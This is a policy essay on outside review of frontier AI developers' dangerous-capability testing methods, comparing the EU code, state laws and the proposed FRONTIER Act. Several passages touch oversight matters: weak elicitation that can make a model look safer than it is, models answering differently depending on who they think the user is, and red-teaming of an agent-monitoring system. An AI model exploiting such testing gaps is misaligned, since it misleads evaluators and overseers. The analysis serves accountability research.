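The Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations can do rigorous and secure outside assessments and that technical standards for capability evaluations are lacking. The situation had not changed much a year later, when Krywko (2026) reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. He quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and thinks an audit team must match every role on the development team. Hardly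 anyone could staff a full audit of a frontier developer by that standard.

A review of one test protocol needs a much smaller team. OpenAI found three qualified reviewers for gpt-oss in one summer. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers for audit work, and academics could read a protocol part-time. The shortage also partly results from low demand, because few people will train for work that companies rarely commission. The same shortage affects outside testing, but developers still commission it.

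If reviewers have to give a verdict, the lack of a standard means that two qualified teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same protocol, and a company could choose the more lenient team. The lack of a standard matters less if reviewers only give advice. METR, for example, could see without one that a staff survey whose most reassuring answer was "<50% chance" couldn't show that a risk was very low.

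Developers also change their tests often. Brundage and colleagues observe that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months, so an approved method could soon be out of date. OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical biology tests within one release. However, all four High biology tests it used for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, so a review of them in 2025 would have been useful for more than a year. New tests have had the least scrutiny, which is a reason to review them promptly.

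### Discretion and weak incentives

Charnock and colleagues collected three companies' safety framework commitments on outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to using it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". This wording lets each company decide when outsiders are needed, although Anthropic has since added outside reviews of some risk reports. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on what its system cards contain about outsiders' findings, and xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

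None of these companies says it wants to keep control for its own sake. The Forum argues that developers should bring in assessors at the times, and to the depth, most likely to produce useful information. This makes sense for a small update to a model far below every threshold. It is less convincing for a model just below a threshold, because that is when the developer has the strongest commercial reason not to invite a second opinion.

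Where no law requires a review, a company also gains little from commissioning one. Brundage and colleagues hope that audited companies will win more customers and get better insurance terms, but they admit that market pressure may be too weak. Some developers hardly depend on business customers, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Competitors can also make similar safety claims without paying for a review.

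An industry can decide that outside checks are in its own interest. Early American aviation leaders supported the 1926 law that introduced federal certification because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without better safety standards. American drugs, by contrast, did not need approval before sale until after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

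### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, November 2026) examines what outside evaluations lead to today. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

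They then looked for a response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented it and explicitly credited the finding. It also had to be a specific mitigation in proportion to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case led to binding action.

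The 86 per cent may include flaws that companies fixed, because the study counts a fix as no response if the company didn't announce it or didn't mention who found the flaw. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57 per cent instead of 14. Deciding whether a mitigation is proportionate also takes judgment. Casper co-wrote both *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argue for more outside scrutiny, though the study's definitions are clear enough for others to check the coding.

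Even so, the result supports the explanation that companies lack incentives. If a company can usually avoid publicly answering a significant finding, another outside report puts little pressure on it. The study covers findings about models and developers in general and does not single out reviews of test methods. OpenAI's better record in the gpt-oss review isn't comparable, because it had limited the reviewers in advance to suggesting changes it could make quickly.

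### The case for reviewing methods

A developer profits when its own test gives a reassuring result. Brundage and colleagues add that close-knit teams tend to suppress their doubts, which could happen even in a company with no money at stake. They note that the British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Reviews of evaluation methods have also found errors. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that overstated scores, and METR discovered that Anthropic had reported a missing survey answer as a reassuring one.

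Neither correction changed a release decision. No methodology review is yet publicly known to have revealed a dangerous capability that the developer's tests had missed. The closest case is METR's opinion in November 2026 that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed a threshold the company thought they had not reached.

Outside tests can also repeat the developer's mistakes. OpenAI explains in its May 2026 advice for evaluators that it gives them specific guidance on eliciting its models' full abilities. This is sensible, since inexperienced outsiders might otherwise get low scores. But if the guidance omits a useful technique, the company's test and the outside test may miss the same capability. Someone who reads the guidance and the protocol is more likely to notice the omission.

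In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported another possible source of error. According to Krywko, they kept the task the same but changed what a model was told about its user. Models told that the user worked at an AI company tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer. The effects were small on average, but a reviewer could reasonably ask what a developer's test prompts reveal about the user.

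Finally, outsiders can't interpret a score without knowing how the developer produced it. OpenAI tells outside evaluators that "capability claims are only as strong as the elicitation behind them", and the same applies to its own results. A system card can't contain everything readers need, partly because some of it is dangerous or secret, so someone those readers trust has to read the rest.

### The case against

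A review can make people more confident than they should be. Brundage and colleagues point out that much of the public believes a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and a method reviewer has even less protection against it, because a company could submit an excellent plan and then run a different test. Chiodo warns that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

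Laws that require audits can have the same weakness. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more fundamental objection: the system puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies may continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Better test methods don't solve this, since even an excellent test that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute says that its own evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments. On this view, methodology reviews add respectability to a process that should not decide whether companies may build such models at all.

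That is a strong argument against treating a favourable review as permission to proceed, but a weaker one against reviewing tests that companies already use to make release decisions. A reviewer who asks whether a test could have found the capability makes the developer justify its reassuring result, which moves a little of the burden back to the company.

Reviewers also depend on the companies they review. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside evaluators whose work their system cards cite. The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. One reader commented on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that an assessor who finds something bad can either speak up and lose access or keep quiet and lose integrity. The reader compares this to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that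 stayed quiet about fraud at its client, the energy company Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron was paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it can't lose a fee as Andersen could. But it depends on companies for access, and if one stopped working with it, METR would lose much of its evidence about that company. METR took part in all six public reviews, and no other organisation has comparable experience of this work. Its criticism of Anthropic in May and November 2026 shows that dependence doesn't always silence a reviewer, though a reviewer with a weaker reputation might act differently.

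A third objection is that approval can discourage a developer from replacing a test with a better one, since the new test would need another review. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how model developers adjust their training in response to benchmark results, so a fixed test may gradually measure how well the developer has prepared for it. The gpt-oss review didn't have this effect, since OpenAI added a test in response to it. But those reviewers only gave advice, and certifying methods could well make developers more reluctant to change them.

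The last objection is that independent tests are a better use of scarce experts. Buck distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence. A methodology review mostly analyses facts the developer has produced, while an independent test produces new ones. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that independent researchers cover more ground than a company's own staff or contractors and can respond quickly to new problems. In May 2026, for example, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the company's report.

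If there were money and staff for only one of the two, an independent test would often be the better choice, especially for a new kind of danger. But reviewing a protocol takes much less money and staff time than building a test, and many of the results developers use to decide on releases come from their own tests. The Belfer Center study also weakens this objection, because it found few public responses to outsiders' findings, most of which presumably came from independent tests. A company can dismiss an unwelcome outside result by blaming the method, but this would be harder if reviewers had already compared that method with the company's own.

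### Promises of deeper access

In September 2026, the heads of the largest developers became much more open to outside scrutiny, at least in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Charnock and colleagues report that he committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

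Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay and based it on the private regulator of American stockbrokers.

Some people who assess or study AI companies are sceptical. Chiodo called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to redact sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Chiodo thinks even this concedes too much. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, described evaluators working alongside staff as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". One advantage of the more modest arrangement, in which a reviewer only reads documents for a few weeks, is that the reviewer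 has less time to form ties with staff.

These promises weaken the companies' other objections. A company that can give outsiders a desk and access like an employee's can hardly cite secrecy or staff time as reasons not to show them a test plan. But the promises don't ensure that anyone will read the plan. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and the models' alignment. The proposed industry body would test models. Unless companies also ask the evaluators to review test protocols, outsiders could get far more access and still never examine how a developer decided that its model can't help someone build a weapon.

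### Which reasons hold

The shortage of reviewers is a strong reason not to require formal vetting of every frontier model at once. If vetting were required before enough people could do it, companies would get hurried approvals from whoever was available. Legal exposure is also an obstacle while reviews are voluntary, because a company that seeks one takes on a risk that its competitors avoid by not asking. Neither reason justifies refusing a small advisory review of the one or two tests that decide a release.

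Better review terms, such as having reviewers read the methods on site and start early, could largely resolve the objections about trade secrets, hazardous details, time and changing methods. There will be exceptions, such as a classified test or an elicitation technique so valuable that a company will show it to nobody. In those cases, the company could name the test it is withholding and let reviewers examine the others.

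Companies understandably prefer to keep their discretion, since none likes to let outsiders set its timetable, but this preference gives the public no reason to accept less scrutiny. Companies can act on it because they are neither rewarded for submitting their methods nor required to, which has no bearing on whether a review would be worthwhile.

A company's response to a modest offer could show which reasons matter to it. Under the offer, two or three qualified reviewers would read one protocol on the company's premises three months before launch and give advice without a verdict. They would publish a short account, from which the company could remove only confidential or hazardous information. Most of the practical objections would no longer apply, though some legal risk would remain. If the company still refused and gave no specific reason, it would most likely be because it preferred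 to keep control.

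## What laws and industry schemes require

No law in force in December 2026 requires developers to show their evaluation protocols to outside reviewers. The European Union expects outside tests from companies that have signed its code of practice. California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved, and Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, comes closest to formal vetting, but it covers a company's whole safety framework rather than its tests in particular.

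| Rule or scheme | What outsiders have to do | In force | Companies covered | Who picks the outsiders | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Run tests, with two exceptions | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The developer | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
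| California SB 53 | Nothing, but the developer discloses how far they were involved | January 2026 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The developer, if it uses any | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Nothing, with similar disclosure | January 2027 | As in California | The developer, if it uses any | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Check compliance | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | As in California | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
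| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Check that the developer followed its own framework | Not law | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The developer | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Judge whether the framework is adequate | Not law | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The developer, from licensed organisations | $1 million per violation per day |
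| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory | January 2027, with state criteria due by January 2028 | Organisations that apply to be verifiers | The developer, if it wants one | Loss of the verifier's designation |
| Frontier AI auditing proposal | Examine claims, methods and practices | Proposal | Leading developers | The developer, on standard terms | None |
| Industry standards body | Run tests | Under discussion | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
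| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the agreement covers | Promised in September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | None |

### Outside tests under the EU Code

The Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show the European Commission how it complies by other means.

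The main commitment, in Appendix 3.5, is to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The evaluators have to run tests, but the developer doesn't have to show them its own protocol. A developer can therefore meet the commitment with an outside test that fails for the same reason as its own.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The developer makes this comparison itself, largely from benchmark scores. If it elicits the new model's capabilities poorly, the model could look safer than it is, and the developer could then skip the outside test that might have exposed the mistake.

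The other exception applies when a developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, companies could plausibly use this exception often. They must justify either exception in a report to the Commission's AI Office, but they don't have to publish the full report.

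### Disclosure and audits in the American states

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The summary must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer can lawfully report that none did. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's authors removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

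New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has much the same requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built on one template. A long list of outside tests in the resulting disclosures may mislead readers into thinking that somebody has also checked the company's own tests.

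The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to conduct an audit every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires such experts could probably qualify.

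The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may forbid note-taking and copying, and may insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. The finished report has to include:

- whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
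- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls
- the audit's methods, the staff involved, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even on request, these offices are entitled only to a redacted version. The company must describe and justify its redactions.

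The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. A company with revenue of $20 billion would face the same maximum in Illinois, but up to $600 million under the EU's AI Act. A company would probably worry more about a published report that it had broken its own policy than about the Illinois fine.

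### A weak protocol, faithfully followed

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a step from documenting a process to showing that it is "actually operating as intended". This is progress, but a test can operate as intended and still be unable to detect the danger it is meant to look for.

Suppose a company's framework requires it to test a model on the laboratory questions described earlier, with one attempt per question and no tools, and to add stronger safeguards if the model reaches the beginners' score of 60 per cent. The model scores 40 per cent, but would have scored 65 with a search tool and a few more attempts. The auditor finds that the company published its framework, ran the test on the correct model before release, reported the score accurately and had senior staff review it. The company therefore passes the audit and releases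 a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards.

The following table applies the Illinois law to this and other faults, assuming that the auditor is competent and reads the logs.

| Fault | Would the audit catch it? |
|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its framework prescribes | Yes |
| It tested an early snapshot, although the framework specifies the final model | Yes |
| It raised the threshold after seeing the score | Yes, if the framework states the threshold |
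| It left a higher-scoring run out of its published results | Probably, because the omission could make them misleading |
| It used one bare prompt and no tools | Only if the framework promises more |
| The human baseline came from too few people | Only if the framework sets a minimum |
| The questions test a skill that attackers don't need | No |

An ambitious auditor could also question a company's public claims, because the audit covers the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company announces that its model "cannot" help a beginner and its only evidence is a test with one bare prompt, the auditor could ask whether that is misleading. But the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most companies that followed common practice. A company whose own staff had warned it about the prompt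 would have a weaker defence.

The law also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates recognised standards and industry best practices. If a good standard for elicitation appeared and a company adopted it, the auditor could check the company's tests against it. Another clause allows a federal law to substitute for the Illinois one only if, among other things, it requires audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This wording is broader than the clause that creates the audit, and may support a broader reading of that clause. Auditors who want to avoid a dispute with their client will probably choose the narrower reading.

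Compliance audits also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Illinois can fine a developer for departing from its own framework, so each precise promise is one it could be fined for breaking. If a framework commits to testing a helpful-only model, with fine-tuning and 59 trials of each task, an auditor can check all three, but the auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate elicitation." The law requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a good framework quietly but does little about one that was vague from the beginning.

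### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft federal law on AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two levels of outside scrutiny.

Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, a requirement worded much like Illinois's. Unlike in Illinois, the auditor would check compliance only with the company's own framework, not with the ban on misleading statements, but would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. The federal government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out the vaguest ones.

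Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. A framework has to cover how the company sets its thresholds and tests models against them, so a conscientious verifier would have to ask whether the tests, including the single bare prompt, could detect the danger.

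The verifier would have good reason to look for problems, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified were inadequately safeguarded. The exception would be if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out. Its responsible partner would sign a certificate that the report is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from qualified people without conflicts of interest. The report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't suppress it. No reviewer of a frontier developer has worked under comparable accountability. Verifiers would probably respond by recommending every precaution they could think of, to protect themselves.

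As in formal vetting, the bill requires review by qualified, independent people who are accountable for their opinion, but it doesn't require them to examine a test before the developer runs it or relies on it. The verifier must report at least every six months and could report more often, but developers can release models more frequently than that minimum. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other.

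The standard for the verifier's judgement is also very hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two capable organisations could easily reach opposite answers. Experts are more likely to agree on the much narrower question of whether a particular test would have detected a particular ability.

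CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan. OpenAI had already proposed something similar in its June framework, which would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also override the states, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets of that clause. OpenAI may sincerely want outside verification, but it would also gain a single national rule in place of several state ones.

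The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

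The bill would give the government 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier. Even if Congress passed the bill as early as January 2027, these developers could wait until at least mid-2028 to hire one if the government used its full 180 days.

### California's rules for the verifiers

California approved two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 2028, a way to designate independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state will thus examine these organisations' methods before anyone has to examine those of the AI companies they check.

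No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. SB 813 does offer companies a modest benefit, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. This slightly eases the worry that a review can only produce evidence against the company that requested it.

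The other law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. It bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic during METR's November assessment, which such a rule would forbid, but the rule probably wouldn't have applied because METR's work was voluntary and SB 813 defines covered audits as those that assess controls needed to comply with state law. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing an employer they had left in the previous 12 months. The legislature replaced those fixed periods with a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence.

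The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, spent on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. METR needed AI because there was so much material to read. The Illinois law would presumably allow such support, since it lets developers pay their auditors. But a rule about financial interests doesn't address an investigator's reliance on a company's models to analyse that company's failure.

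### The auditing proposal and the industry body

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would cover test methods more directly than any of these laws. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would also have to protect the validity of evaluations, which depends partly on whether a test measures the right thing and resembles real conditions.

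The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

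A methodology review can be useful even at the lowest level. If a company honestly shares a plan that uses only one bare prompt, the reviewer can see the weakness without special powers. The higher levels matter when the company might not be honest about its plan or results.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a capability test, a new tool or a better elicitation technique could be such a change. They propose an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Companies would still join voluntarily unless governments required audits for public contracts or insurers demanded them.

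The industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed in September 2026 would test models, not review test methods. It was inspired by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers. That regulator has force because federal law requires most brokers to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve its rules. An AI body without similar backing could set a good example, but a developer that disliked its findings could leave. The body could also greatly improve test methods by writing a common protocol and opening it to outside criticism. If it kept the protocol private, a weak method could spread to every member at once.

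### Embedded evaluators so far

Two small engagements came before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host embedded evaluators. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research staff spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

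METR's eleven-week stay at Anthropic had also begun before the promises. It was much more thorough, but it measured the pace of research. OpenAI named its first embedded assessors in November. Evaluators working inside developers have not published any examination of a protocol for testing biological or cyber capabilities.

Outside evaluators could review a company's capability evaluation methods without a new promise from the company if it accepted a recommendation by Charnock and colleagues. The company would give evaluators any further information they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. An evaluator who came to study agent monitoring could then also ask for the biology evaluation protocol. If the company refused, the evaluator could report the refusal in the proposed quarterly reports. Without a law or a binding contract, though, the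 company could still end the arrangement.

### Mandates now or standards first

One argument for a mandate is that the voluntary approach has produced only one published review of a biology and cyber protocol in nearly two years. A mandate would spread the legal risk and delay across all large developers and create steady demand for reviewers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers to judge adequacy instead of writing technical standards into law. The methods could then change as the models do.

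Waiting for standards before requiring audits also has drawbacks. Legislators first delayed the audits in SB 53 until 2030, which would have left years for standards to develop, and then removed the audit requirement. People also develop review standards partly by doing reviews. For example, METR's advice on wording staff surveys came from reading Anthropic's.

Those who want standards before audits can point to the Illinois law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No such standard exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI safety. The first auditors will have to improvise, and checking that a document exists is much easier than checking that a test works. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems. Once companies have paid for systems to pass a particular checklist,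 they will resist a better one. Industry critics have a different objection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft.

The lack of standards is a good reason not to make a release depend on a reviewer's verdict, but a weak reason not to require companies to seek advice. A law could require any company that uses its own tests to clear a model to have qualified outsiders read the protocol first, and to publish their recommendations and its replies, leaving out secret or hazardous details. The company could reject the advice but would have to explain why.

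Illinois could add such a duty fairly easily, because its emergency management agency must report every year from January 2029 and recommend any changes to the law. The first audits should be public by then, so the agency can check whether any auditor examined anything beyond compliance.
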